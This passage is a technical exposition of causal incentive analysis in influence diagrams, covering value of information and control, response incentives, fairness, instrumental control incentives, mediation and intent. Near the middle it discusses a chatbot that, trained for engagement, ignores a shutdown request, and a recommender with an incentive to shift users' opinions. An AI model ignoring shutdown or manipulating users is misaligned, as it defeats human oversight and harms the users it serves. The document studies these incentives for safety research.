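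Suppose it rains on half of all days and the forecast is right 90% of the time, whether or not it rains. The grass turns green if it rains or if Mr Jones waters it. He gains 10 units of utility from green grass and loses 4 by watering. If he ignores the forecast, he gets 6 by always watering and an average of 5 by never watering. After a forecast of rain, he gets an average of 9 by not watering and 6 by watering. After a forecast of dry weather, he gets an average of 1 by not watering and 6 by watering. The two forecasts are equally likely, so if he waters only when the forecast is dry, he gets an average of (9 + 6) / 2 = 7.5.

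| What Mr Jones can see or set | Best policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only whether the newspaper has arrived | Always water | 6 |
| Sees the newspaper and the forecast | Water after a dry forecast | 7.5 |
| Sees the newspaper, the forecast and the weather itself | Water if it is dry | 8 |
| Sees the newspaper and the forecast, and sets the weather | Make it rain and never water | 10 |

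### What an observation is worth

An observation is *material* if taking it away lowers the highest expected utility the agent can achieve. The forecast is material, because without it Mr Jones can earn only 6. The newspaper's arrival is not. Shachter (2016), in *Decisions and Dependence in Influence Diagrams*, distinguishes materiality from responsiveness, which concerns whether a decision affects another variable. (Despite the similar name, a response incentive concerns effects in the opposite direction, from other variables to the decision.)

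*Value of information* extends materiality to variables the agent does not observe. We add an arrow from the variable to the decision and check whether the new observation would be material. For Mr Jones, seeing the weather itself is worth 8 − 7.5 = 0.5. It would be worth 2 if he had no forecast, so the value of an observation depends on what else the agent sees. The variable can't be a descendant of the decision, because the new arrow would then create a cycle. Adding the arrow never requires changing a function, since the decision doesn't have one yet.

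If O is the agent's only observation, the best expected utility with it is

Σ P(o) × max_d E[U | d, o],

because the agent can pick the best option for each value of O. Without it, the agent has to pick one option for every case, which gives

max_d Σ P(o) × E[U | d, o].

Both expressions use only the probability of each observation and the average utility of each option given that observation. An ordinary influence diagram contains these numbers. The arrow between the weather and the forecast can point either way, as long as the probabilities are right. Everitt and colleagues note that their results on materiality and value of information don't require a causal diagram.

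We compare a world with the forecast to a world without it by subtracting one average from another. The difference is the same however we pair up the days in the two worlds, so the comparison doesn't require the counterfactual of how Mr Jones would have fared without the forecast on a day when he actually had it.

The calculation assumes that Mr Jones makes good use of whatever he sees. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that value of information makes sense only for an agent that adapts to having more or less information. If Mr Jones waters every day out of habit, he would lose nothing without the forecast, even though it is worth 1.5 to someone who would follow it.

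### What control is worth

A variable X has positive *value of control* if the agent could do better by choosing the rule for X as well as its own policy. In symbols,

max_π E_π[U] < max_{π, g} E_π[U_g],

where π is a policy and g is a new function for X with the same inputs as the old one.

Mr Jones would gain 2.5 from controlling the weather. He would also gain from controlling the forecast, because he could make it match the weather exactly and earn 8 instead of 7.5. But fixing the forecast at "rain" would leave him with no information, and he would be back to earning 6.

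Shachter and Heckerman make the same point in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* about a firm that sees a forecast of demand before deciding how much stock to hold. Setting the forecast to "highest demand" doesn't bring in any customers, so the firm should pay nothing to do that, but it should pay to make the forecast more accurate.

In another of their examples, a person wants more disposable income. Being able to choose to pay no income tax would be good news, but learning that they will pay none is probably bad news, because it suggests they have lost their job. Setting the tax rate changes how tax depends on income. Only setting the rate is control as defined above, since that definition lets the new rule take the variable's causes into account.

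Unlike value of information, value of control requires the arrows to be causal, as the earlier example of the coin and its display showed. If we drew the arrow from forecast to weather, control of the forecast would appear to be worth 1.5 instead of 0.5, because Mr Jones could make rain 90% likely by setting the forecast to "rain".

A CID with the right arrows is enough. Choosing a new rule for X amounts to replacing X's probability table. The product formula for interventions then gives the expected utility, so we are again comparing two averages.

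The new rule may also use X's background variable, which does not appear in a CID, but in a SCIM this makes no difference. The variable is independent of the other background variables and affects the rest of the model only through X's old function, which the new rule has replaced. The new rule can therefore use it only to randomize, and randomizing never does better on average than the best deterministic choice.

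If background variables could depend on one another, X's background variable might carry useful information. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* compares a gambler who notices which slot machine they feel drawn to with one who ignores this and plays at random. Suppose a hidden coin determines which of two machines a gambler is drawn to, and only the other machine pays out. A gambler who follows the inclination never wins, one who chooses at random wins half the time, and one who notices the inclination and does the opposite always wins.

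Here the inclination is the background variable for the gambler's choice. To calculate the value of a rule that uses the inclination, we need to know how often gamblers who would have played one machine would win on the other. This frequency is counterfactual because it combines what a gambler would have done with the result of doing something else.

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) uses a two-headed arrow to represent unobserved factors that influence two variables. In a SCIM, the coin would have to be a node. A new rule for the choice could then depend explicitly on the coin, and we could again calculate the value of control from probability tables.

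### What an optimal decision responds to

Value of information and value of control describe what an agent would gain from abilities it may not have. A response incentive concerns what an optimal agent does with the observations it already has. A policy *responds* to a variable X if, for some value x and some list of background values ε that could occur,

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε).

D(ε) is the decision the agent makes in case ε, and D_x(ε) is the decision it would have made in the same case if someone had set X to x. There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X.

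Mr Jones's only optimal policy is to water after a dry forecast and not after a forecast of rain. If someone changed a dry forecast to "rain", he would not water, so there is a response incentive on the forecast. There is also a response incentive on the weather, although he can't see it. Changing the weather from dry to wet raises the probability of a rain forecast from 10% to 90%, so it must change the forecast, and therefore his decision, on at least 80% of days. There is no response incentive on how green the grass later becomes, because that can't affect a decision he has already made.

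If watering cost nothing, there would be no response incentive on the forecast either, since always watering would be optimal.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues stress that these interventions happen after the agent has settled on a policy, so it can't adapt its policy to them. Mr Jones responds to a forged forecast exactly as he would to a real one, even if his grass dies. For value of information and value of control, the agent instead chooses a new policy to suit the changed situation.

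Carey extends the definition to sets of variables. If two websites copy the same forecast, Mr Jones can follow either and ignore the other, so neither has a response incentive on its own. But changing both would change his decision under every optimal policy, so the pair has one. Carey's version also allows someone to replace a variable's rule instead of fixing its value. This makes the definition no broader, because in each case the new rule produces a value, and fixing the variable at that value would have the same effect on the decision.

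### Useful observations that the decision does not respond to

Everitt and colleagues present response incentives as extending materiality from observations to everything that influences an optimal decision. In a particular model, however, an observation can be material without having a response incentive, and vice versa.

Suppose Mr Jones sees a forecast on television and also on a website that copies the television forecast. The television forecast is not material, because he could get the same information from the website. But there is still a response incentive on it, because if it changed, the website would change too, and so would his decision, whichever of the two he follows.

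In the opposite case, a cook has to report the weight of some flour in a bowl, given the weight of the empty bowl and the total weight on a scale. The bowl's weight is material because the total alone doesn't reveal how much flour there is. Yet if the same flour had been in a heavier bowl, the total would have risen by the bowl's extra weight, and the cook would have subtracted the heavier bowl and reported the same answer. The best policy needs the bowl's weight even though the decision doesn't respond to changes in it.

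The counterfactuals in these examples are easy to work out, because the website copies the television exactly and the scale adds two weights. But when a mechanism involves chance, whether a response incentive exists can depend on facts that no intervention reveals.

### A decision that flips while its distribution stays the same

In the fair-coin family from earlier, the light W is on half the time whichever way we set the switch X. We now add an agent that sees the light and makes a report D of whether it is on. The utility U is 1 if D = W and 0 otherwise. The arrows are X → W, W → D, W → U and D → U. The only optimal policy is to report correctly whether the light is on.

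The light follows the switch in a share q of cases and does the opposite in another share q, so flipping the switch changes the report in a share 2q of cases:

| | q = 0 | q = 0.25 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of reporting "on" after do(X = 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of reporting "on" after do(X = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best expected utility | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value of seeing the light | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
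| Value of control of the switch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of cases in which flipping the switch changes the report | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Response incentive on the switch? | No | Yes | Yes |

When q = 0.5, the switch determines every report, in the sense that each would have been different had the switch been in the other position. But half of the reports would change from "on" to "off" and the other half from "off" to "on", so the proportions would stay the same.

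If an intervention on X changes the distribution of D, at least one individual decision must have changed, so the policy responds to X. But an unchanged distribution doesn't show that the policy ignores X. Shachter and Heckerman similarly warn that people often wrongly assume a decision can't affect a variable that is statistically independent of it.

The value of information or control is a difference between two averages, so it doesn't depend on how we pair the outcomes. A response incentive does depend on the pairing, because we need to know whether the reports with the switch up and with it down differ *in the same case*. Carey acknowledges that response incentives therefore depend on a cross-world quantity, the joint distribution of the decision and what it would have been after an intervention.

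The uncertainty here is about the environment, not the agent. We can't tell whether the switch affects the light, but an experiment reveals the agent's response to W. If we set the light ourselves, the agent always reports correctly whether it is on or off.

At q = 0, there is no response incentive on the switch. An arrow shows only that influence is possible, so the graph permits a response incentive there but doesn't guarantee one.

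One could avoid the problem by redefining a response as a change in the distribution of the decision. Response incentives would then depend only on the effects of interventions, which experiments can measure. This might be all we want to know about a light and a switch, but it is less satisfactory when each case is a person whom the decision affects.

### Response incentives and counterfactual fairness

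The grade predictor's decisions affect individual applicants. Suppose there are two racial groups of equal size and two schools, A and B. Students from A get a high grade with probability 0.8, and those from B with probability 0.3. The predictor receives a reward of 1 for correctly predicting whether a grade is high or low. Its inputs are each applicant's school and gender, and its only optimal policy is to predict a high grade for students from A and a low grade for students from B.

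Everitt and colleagues use a definition of fairness that Matt Kusner and others proposed in 2017. A policy π is *counterfactually fair* with respect to a sensitive attribute A if

P_π(D_{a′} = d | pa, a) = P_π(D = d | pa, a)

for every decision d, every set of observations pa that occurs together with the attribute value a, and every alternative value a′. For the predictor, this means taking all applicants of the same race, school and gender, and asking how likely each prediction would have been if their race had been different. Those probabilities must equal the actual ones.

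Suppose 80% of one group attend school A, compared with 20% of the other. Changing race would then change the school, and therefore the prediction, for between 60% and 100% of applicants. We can't determine the exact share from these rates, but any share above zero makes the predictor counterfactually unfair.

Now suppose half of each group attends school A. The average predictions for the two groups are then identical, as in the fair-coin family. Race may have no effect on anyone's school, in which case the predictor is counterfactually fair. Or perhaps every applicant would have gone to the other school and received the opposite prediction if their race had been different.

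Everitt and colleagues prove that a sensitive attribute has a response incentive exactly when all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to it. One direction of the proof is short. Without a response incentive, some optimal policy never changes its decision when the attribute changes. Its decision probabilities therefore don't change either, so the policy is counterfactually fair.

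The other direction must account for policies that randomize. If a school's students are equally likely to get high and low grades, either prediction is optimal. A predictor could then toss a coin and predict "high" on heads for one race and on tails for the other. Each applicant would have the same chance of a high prediction whatever their race, so the policy is fair by this definition, even though changing any applicant's race would reverse the prediction.

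To rule out a response incentive, the proof constructs a deterministic optimal policy from the original one. It lists the possible decisions in a fixed order and, for each set of observations, chooses the first one that the original policy sometimes makes. This does not reduce expected utility, because an optimal policy randomises only between equally good options. Fairness is supposed to ensure that the original policy selects from the same set of decisions after the attribute changes. If it does, the new policy makes the same choice before and after.

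This last step requires that each person could have had any value of the attribute, a condition missing from the theorem. Suppose every applicant is of one race and attends school A, B or C. The optimal prediction is "high" for A and "low" for B, and either is optimal for C. If the applicants had been of another race, half the students at C would have gone to A and half to B, while those at A and B would have stayed there. An optimal policy that tosses a coin for students at C is counterfactually fair, because they have a 50% chance of a high prediction either way. But whichever prediction an optimal policy makes for C, some students there would have received the other one if their race had been different, so there is still a response incentive. The problem disappears if the population includes both races and, as in the grade predictor's diagram, nothing else in the model influences race.

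Response incentives distinguish unfairness that is merely possible from unfairness that the objective encourages. Each applicant's gender is an input to the predictor, so a badly trained predictor could use it. But in this example gender carries no information about grades, and optimal predictions don't respond to it.

Value of information is a poor guide to this kind of fairness. When 80% of one group and 20% of the other attend school A, the predictor is right 75% of the time. Adding race as an input would not improve this accuracy, because race affects grades only through the school, which is already an input. Race therefore has no value of information, although every optimal policy is unfair with respect to race.

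Everitt and colleagues suggest hiding the school from the predictor. Race then can't influence any of the predictor's inputs, so the response incentive disappears, but accuracy falls to 55%. Race now has value of information, because access to it would raise accuracy to 65%. They warn that a predictor can in effect gain this access when its inputs correlate with race in unexpected ways.

People disagree about whether every response to a sensitive attribute is unfair. Carey describes a dispute over admissions at Berkeley, where women had a higher rejection rate because they often applied to more selective departments. Silvia Chiappa has argued that when gender affects admission through applicants' free choice of department, the effect is not unfair from the college's perspective. That defence is harder to make for the grade predictor, since the example gives no reason to think applicants freely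 chose their schools. In either case, a response incentive shows that the attribute affects optimal decisions, but not whether the causal path is acceptable.

### When a response is desirable

We usually want an AI system to respond to an instruction to shut down. In one of Carey's examples, a chatbot talks to a person who is equally likely to value the conversation or be worse off for it. Continuing is worth 1 to the person in the first case and −1 in the second, while shutting down is worth 0 in both.

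Suppose the person asks the chatbot to stop exactly when the conversation is harming them, and the chatbot can't influence this request. If the chatbot's utility is the benefit to the person, its only optimal policy is to stop when asked and otherwise continue, which gives an average utility of 0.5. Without seeing the request, the best average it could achieve is 0. The request is therefore material and has a response incentive.

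Carey's chatbot is instead trained to maximise the time the person spends talking to it. If ignoring the request always prolongs the conversation, continuing regardless is optimal, so there is no response incentive.

But a response incentive doesn't guarantee that the chatbot responds in the right way. If its utility were the harm to the person, its only optimal policy would be to continue when asked to stop and to stop when the person wanted to continue. That policy would still respond to the request, so the response incentive would remain. Carey therefore treats obedience as a separate condition, which requires the system to follow every shutdown instruction it receives.

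## Instrumental control incentives and effects that pass through one variable

Value of control includes control that an agent cannot exercise, such as a chess program's control over its opponent's resignation or Mr Jones's control over the weather. Carey and colleagues wanted a concept that covers only control the agent can exercise.

### Joining two effects

One example is a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and has to decide whether to put a lecture online. Putting it online changes attendance, which changes the test results. Illness also changes attendance, but the lecturer has no influence over who falls ill. The lecturer should therefore count as having an incentive to control attendance but not illness.

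The definition joins the decision's effect on a variable X to X's effect on utility. It does so with the nested counterfactual U_{X_d}, the utility when the agent follows its policy but X takes the value it would have had under decision d. In the 2021 version by Everitt and colleagues, there is an instrumental control incentive on X in a context pa (a particular set of observations) if, for every optimal policy π*,

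E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π*[U | pa].

If the decision can't affect X, X_d is the value X has anyway, so the two sides are equal. They are also equal if X can't affect utility.

For the content recommender, which has only one context and one optimal policy, the two sides are the 1 and 1.8 clicks calculated earlier. There is therefore an instrumental control incentive on opinions. Here is how opinions compare with two other variables, if we give impressionability its own node:

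| Variable | Gain if the recommender could set it | Clicks if it had its value under apolitical posts | Instrumental control incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the user is impressionable | 1.2 | 1.8 | No |
| The user's opinions after the posts | 1.2 | 1 | Yes |
| Clicks | 1.2 | 0 | Yes |

Full control of any of the three variables would raise the average to 3 clicks, so they all have the same value of control. They differ in the last two columns because posts can't make a user impressionable.

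An agent can also have an instrumental control incentive on a variable that has no value of control. The earlier example where W copies the decision and U = W + D is such a case if W can only be 0 or 1.

*MONA* (2025) uses instrumental control incentives to compare ways of training agents that take a sequence of actions. An ordinary reinforcement learner can have such an incentive on every later state and reward, but an agent trained with MONA can have one only on the state immediately after its action and on the reward and approval it gets for that state.

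### Which policies, contexts and alternatives?

Both papers require the inequality to hold for every optimal policy, but they differ on the context and the alternative decision d. In the 2020 version, the two sides must differ for some d and some context that has positive probability, and both d and the context can vary from one policy to another. The 2021 version fixes one context for all optimal policies and doesn't specify how to choose d.

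Fixing the context does not change whether there is an incentive in at least one context. Suppose that in each context, some optimal policy made the decision's effect on X irrelevant. The agent could then follow that context's policy in each case. The combined policy would also be optimal, and the effect would not matter in any context, so there would be no incentive under the 2020 version either.

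The choice of d matters more. The definition can't require a difference for every d, because one of the possible decisions is the one the agent makes anyway, which leaves X unchanged. Requiring a single d that makes a difference under every optimal policy would be too strict. For example, suppose an agent has to meet a friend at one of two equally good cafés. It sends a message saying which café it has chosen, and its utility is 1 if they both turn up at the same one. Whichever café the agent picks, a message naming the other would make them miss each other. But no single message makes a difference under both optimal policies, since sending the friend to the second café changes nothing if the agent is already going there. The 2020 wording gives the sensible answer, that there is an incentive on the message.

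Both versions require the two sides to differ but don't specify which should be larger. Suppose a drug adds 5 to a patient's utility but causes a headache that subtracts 1. The best decision is to give the drug, for a utility of 4. If the patient took the drug but had no headache, as would be the case without the drug, utility would be 5. The definition therefore implies an instrumental control incentive on the headache, although the agent would rather not cause it. Removing the effect lowers utility from 1.8 to 1 in the recommender example and raises it from 4 to 5 here, so the direction of the change distinguishes a useful effect from a harmful one. Everitt and colleagues do exclude side effects that don't affect utility. If the drug also turned the patient's tongue blue and nobody minded, there would be no incentive on the colour of the tongue.

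### Pearl's natural indirect effect

Statisticians had already studied this quantity under another name. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first presented in 2001, Pearl (2013) considers a treatment that gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. We can find the treatment's direct effect by holding the aspirin dose fixed and comparing treated with untreated patients. We can't isolate the indirect effect this way, because there is no variable on the direct path that we can hold fixed.

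Pearl's solution is to withhold the treatment but give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken if treated. Any change in recovery must then come through the aspirin. In the notation used here, with d* as the reference decision and d as the alternative, the *natural indirect effect* is

NIE = E[U_{d*, X_d}] − E[U_{d*}].

For an instrumental control incentive, the reference is the optimal policy's decision. The recommender's natural indirect effect through opinions is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. In both papers on incentives, an instrumental control incentive corresponds to a natural indirect effect under every optimal policy.

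The choice of reference treatment can determine whether there is an indirect effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. If we start from no treatment, the indirect effect is zero, because aspirin alone does nothing. If we start from treatment and take the aspirin away, the patient no longer recovers. An agent whose best decision is to treat this patient therefore has an instrumental control incentive on aspirin, despite the zero indirect effect from the untreated state.

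The same example shows that direct and indirect effects need not sum to the total effect. Starting from no treatment, both are zero, but the total effect is a full recovery. Pearl proves that the total effect of a change equals its natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, which here is 0 − (−1) = 1. Some definitions of the natural indirect effect already include this reversal. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, define it by keeping the treatment and changing the intermediate variable to its untreated value, which is closer to the incentive definition.

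If an optimal policy chooses randomly between equally good options, there is no single reference decision. *Robust inference on population indirect causal effects* (2017) defines an indirect effect for people who choose their own treatment. It compares their actual outcomes with those they would have if they kept their chosen treatment but the intermediate variable took the value it would have under one fixed treatment. If we replace people's choices with the agent's policy, this effect is the difference between the two sides of the incentive definition.

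### Measuring the incentive without knowing response types

Although the recommender's incentive depends on a cross-world quantity, we can compute the average we need from ordinary experiments.

Take the graph D → X → U with an additional arrow D → U. We want the average of U when the decision is d* and X has the value it would have had under d. We can split this by the value of X:

E[U_{d*, X_d}] = Σₓ E[U_{d*, x} | X_d = x] × P(X_d = x).

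Once we fix the decision and X, the only remaining source of chance in U is its own background variable. The only source of chance in X_d is the background variable for X. These two variables are independent in a SCIM, so learning X_d gives no information about U_{d*, x}, and we can drop the condition:

E[U_{d*, X_d}] = Σₓ E[U | do(D = d*, X = x)] × P(X = x | do(D = d)).

This is the *mediation formula*. One experiment sets the decision to d and records X, and another sets both the decision and X and records utility. If the agent has observations, every term also conditions on the context.

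In the recommender example, apolitical posts never shift opinions, and political posts get 1 click from a user whose opinions have not shifted. The formula gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 1, as before.

It also works when apolitical posts shift some opinions. In the earlier variant with a nested answer of 1.2 clicks, political posts shift half of all users and apolitical posts shift a tenth, who would change their minds whatever they read. Suppose instead that 50% change their minds only after political posts, 10% only after apolitical posts, and 40% never. We can't distinguish these two populations with trials, because each kind of post shifts the same share of users in both. But the formula uses only the share that apolitical posts shift, so it gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 for both. Although the incentive's definition requires counterfactuals, we can therefore measure it without knowing how any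 individual user would have responded.

If the graph is right and the records contain every relevant combination of posts and opinions, we can use the observed frequencies in place of experimental ones.

If something affects both X and U, Pearl's general formula applies the calculation separately within each group that shares a value of this common cause, then averages over the groups. In the earlier model, where impressionable users click more on political posts whatever their opinions, ignoring impressionability gives 1 click instead of 1.8. To use the general formula, we need to know how often impressionable users would click on political posts if their opinions had not shifted. The records contain no impressionable users with unshifted opinions, so someone would have to hold these users' opinions fixed in an experiment. They would still click three times, so there would be no instrumental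 control incentive on opinions.

### What independence assumes about separate worlds

The derivation assumed that X under one decision carries no information about U under another. Steen and Vansteelandt call this *cross-world independence* and stress that no study design can verify it, because even in a trial, we never observe both X under d and U under d* for the same person.

The motivating case is a trial in which researchers invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and sent 552 others a booklet of tips. The researchers wanted to know how much of the workshops' benefit to mental health came through finding work. A hypothetical version with extreme numbers illustrates what could go wrong. Everyone who attends a workshop finds a job, as do half of those who don't attend. Without the workshop, everyone stays depressed. Half of those who attend recover, and this rate stays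 the same if the researchers assign employment themselves.

The mediation formula predicts that half of the people would recover if they attended the workshop but had the employment status they would have had without it. But perhaps those who would have found work anyway recover only if they have a job, while the others recover only if they don't. Then all of them would recover, because each would have the status they need. Both accounts fit every result of the trial, because the trial can't show which participants would have found work without the workshop.

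The second account needs a hidden trait that affects both employment and recovery, so it is not a SCIM on the original graph. A SCIM on that graph excludes such a trait by definition, but the modeller still has to justify assuming that none exists, and in this case even an ideal trial would provide no evidence either way.

### A variable that has to take two values at once

The mediation formula can fail even when the background variables are independent. The switch and the light from the fair-coin family provide an example. The agent sets the switch D, the light Z may or may not respond, and a display X copies the light. Utility U is 1 if the display matches the light and 0 otherwise, minus 0.1 if the agent sets the switch to 1. The arrows are D → Z, Z → X, Z → U, X → U and D → U.

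The display always matches the light, so the best decision is D = 0, with utility 1. To test for an instrumental control incentive on the display, we keep D = 0 but give the display the value it would have had under D = 1. The light stays as it is under D = 0. The display and the light match only if the switch makes no difference to the light in that case.

With q as before, the light ignores the switch in a share 1 − 2q of cases, so expected utility is 1 − 2q:

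| | q = 0 | q = 0.25 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility with D = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Utility with D = 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Utility with D = 0 if someone sets the display to "on" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Utility with D = 0 and the display's value under D = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Instrumental control incentive on the display? | No | Yes | Yes |

Experiments cannot reveal q, so they cannot show whether the incentive is absent or accounts for all of the agent's utility. The mediation formula would give 0.5 for every q. Its derivation fails here because the display's value under D = 1 and utility under D = 0 both depend on the light's background variable, so learning one gives information about the other.

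Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when this happens. For an effect through X, the problem arises when the decision affects a variable Z that in turn affects utility both through X and by a path that avoids X. They call Z a *recanting witness* because it must take one value along the first path and another along the second. Here Z is the light, since the display must receive its value under D = 1 while utility depends directly on its value under D = 0. They prove that if there is a recanting witness, even the results of all possible experiments don't in general determine the effect. If there is none and the background variables are independent, experiments do determine it.

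In their medical example, the drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Pneumonia affects survival directly as well as through antibiotics, so it is a recanting witness for the drug's effect through antibiotics. Headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so experiments can determine the effect through painkillers.

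The proof uses two models in which the witness equals 1 with probability 2/3 under one treatment and 1/3 under the other. Changing the treatment changes the witness for everyone in the first model, but for only a third of people in the second. Every experiment gives the same results in both models, but the nested outcome has probability 1 in the first and 5/6 in the second.

The display example also raises a doubt about what the incentive means. The agent can influence the display only through the light, and the display always copies the light, so no policy could make them differ. There is no instrumental control incentive on the light for any q, because changing the light also changes the display. Everitt and colleagues explain the concept by imagining that the agent could choose the decision's influence on X separately from its other effects. This explanation excludes the chess program's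 power over resignation, but it still allows a separation that the agent may be unable to make.

### Extra assumptions and substitute quantities

Sometimes an assumption about the witness is enough to determine whether there is an incentive. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) cites a proof that natural effects are identifiable if the treatment's effect on the witness is monotonic. If setting the switch to 1 never turns the light off, no case can be of the opposite type, so q is 0. The switch then has no effect on the light, and there is no incentive on the display.

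Alternatively, the witness and X may contribute separately to utility. If the agent earned X + Z − 0.1D instead of a reward for a match, its expected utility would be 1 with or without the change to the display, for every q. Only the average of each variable would matter, not how their values pair up. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, prove a general result of this kind for linear outcome models with no interaction between the two variables.

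When neither assumption is plausible, statisticians often define the effect differently. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that this can preserve the mediation formula without cross-world independence. A common change is to give each person a value of X drawn at random from its distribution under d, instead of the value that person would have had under d. In the display example, the random value matches the light half the time whether we draw it from the distribution under D = 0 or under D = 1. The substitute effect is therefore zero for every q, even when the natural effect is at its maximum.

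*On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) describes the opposite error, using a treatment that changes the intermediate variable only for people whose outcomes don't depend on it. No one's outcome changes through that variable, but drawing its values at random mixes these people with those whose outcomes do depend on it, which can produce an apparent indirect effect.

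Le and colleagues study a more refined substitute, which replaces the witness on one of its two paths with a "twin" drawn at random from the same distribution. This substitute correctly gives zero when a path has no effect on anyone. In the display example it also gives zero when the path has a large effect, because the twin light is unrelated to the real one. In simulations covering 320 settings, the twin effects differed in sign from the natural ones in 5% to 43% of cases, depending on the scenario, and the two differed on which path mattered more in 15% to 56%. The disagreement depended strongly on the correlation between the witness's values under the two treatments, which plays the same role as q and, like q, cannot be observed.

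Others define only effects that an intervention could measure. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) defines natural effects in influence diagrams without nested counterfactuals, and leaves them undefined when it is ambiguous whether the direct effect begins before or after another variable. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory whose claims future trials could test, and proves that it stays closely tied to the counterfactual theory except when there is a recanting witness. In the display example, this approach would require a device that let the agent influence the display and the light separately. We could then measure the effect of using the device, but the agent would have more control than the original one.

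Designers face the same difficulty when they try to remove an incentive. Carey considers rewarding the recommender for the clicks a user would have made after seeing harmless posts that did not change their preferences. This reward is counterfactual, and Carey points out that no experiment can measure counterfactual quantities without further assumptions. In the simplest recommender, assuming that the background variables are independent is enough to estimate the average reward. This assumption is not enough if posts also affect the user's mood and mood affects both opinions and clicks, because mood is then a recanting witness. Carey cites 2022 work by Micah Carroll and others that instead infers users' hidden opinions from gradual changes in their behaviour over long sequences of interactions. This approach requires assumptions about how opinions change and how they affect clicks.

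## Intent, side effects and harm

A drug that gives a patient a headache creates an instrumental control incentive on the headache, even if the agent prescribing the drug would prefer the patient not to have one. Most people would call the headache a side effect. To separate side effects from what the agent was trying to achieve, we have to ask why it chose its action.

### What if the outcome were guaranteed?

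Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, suggest imagining that an effect of an agent's action would have happened anyway. If the agent would then have been just as happy to do something else, it acted in order to bring about that effect.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use a version of this test in SCIMs. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 10 to Bob, the garage is worth 4, and guilt about the car costs him 1:

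| What happens | Bob's utility |
|---|---|
| Bob burns the garage | 5 |
| Bob leaves it alone | 0 |
| Bob leaves it alone but gets the payout anyway | 10 |
| Bob leaves it alone but the car burns anyway | −1 |

Bob intends to get the payout, because if it were guaranteed, he would keep his garage rather than light the fire. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car's destruction were guaranteed. He still has an instrumental control incentive on the car, because his utility would rise from 5 to 6 if the fire spared it.

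For the general definition, let a be the action the agent chose, and let the *reference set* contain the alternatives we compare it with. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the agent intends to affect a variable if that variable belongs to some set Z for which an alternative a′ satisfies

E[U_{a′, Z_a}] ≥ E[U_a],

and no smaller part of Z is enough. The left side is a nested counterfactual: the agent does a′, but the variables in Z take the values that a would have given them.

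The definition uses a set of variables because an agent can have several reasons for an action. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill two people, and either death would be reason enough. Guaranteeing one death wouldn't stop him, so if we tested one variable at a time, we would conclude that he intends neither. If both deaths were guaranteed, he would have no reason to plant the bomb, so he intends both.

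Which outcomes an agent intends can depend on the reference set of alternative actions. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. But if the alternative is a job with the same pay that would please his parents, he intends only to impress her. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner regard this dependence as an advantage, since in the second comparison we take the money for granted.

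So far we have only identified the variables an agent intends to affect. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but we also want to conclude that the surgeon intends survival and not death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) define the intended value as the one that is best for the agent among those it considers possible. Ward and colleagues object that the best outcome may be one the agent can't influence. Suppose a recommender earns the most when users fall asleep with the app running, which it has no way to cause. By the 2018 definition, it intends only this outcome and not the viewing it brings about.

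Ward and colleagues fix this by guaranteeing each outcome only in a set of cases ε, which must also be as small as possible. If a user would have fallen asleep whatever the recommender did, the guarantee changes nothing for that user, so the set excludes them. Ward and colleagues also compare whole policies instead of single actions.

### The agent's own model

A man driving to his uncle's house to murder him is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian. In the man's model of the situation, the pedestrian and the uncle are different people.

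Intent depends on what the agent believes, so both definitions use the agent's own causal model and probabilities, whereas an instrumental control incentive depends on how the environment really works. If Bob wrongly believes his insurance policy will pay out, he still intends to collect the payout.

Intent also requires the agent to believe that its decision can cause the outcome. Here "cause" means *actual cause*, an event that was responsible for an outcome in a particular case. Suppose Jones poisons Smith, but if he hadn't, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. Smith would have died either way, so asking whether he would have lived without the poison doesn't identify it as a cause. Halpern's definition of actual causation lets us hold other variables at their actual values while we change the possible cause. If we remove the poison and hold fixed that Black did not step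 in, Smith lives, so the poisoning is an actual cause of his death.

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. Otherwise the guarantee would make no difference in that case, and the requirement to use as few cases as possible would exclude the case. Jones knows nothing about Black, so in his model Smith dies only because of the poison. The converse doesn't hold, because Bob's fire is an actual cause of the damage to the car even though he didn't intend the damage.

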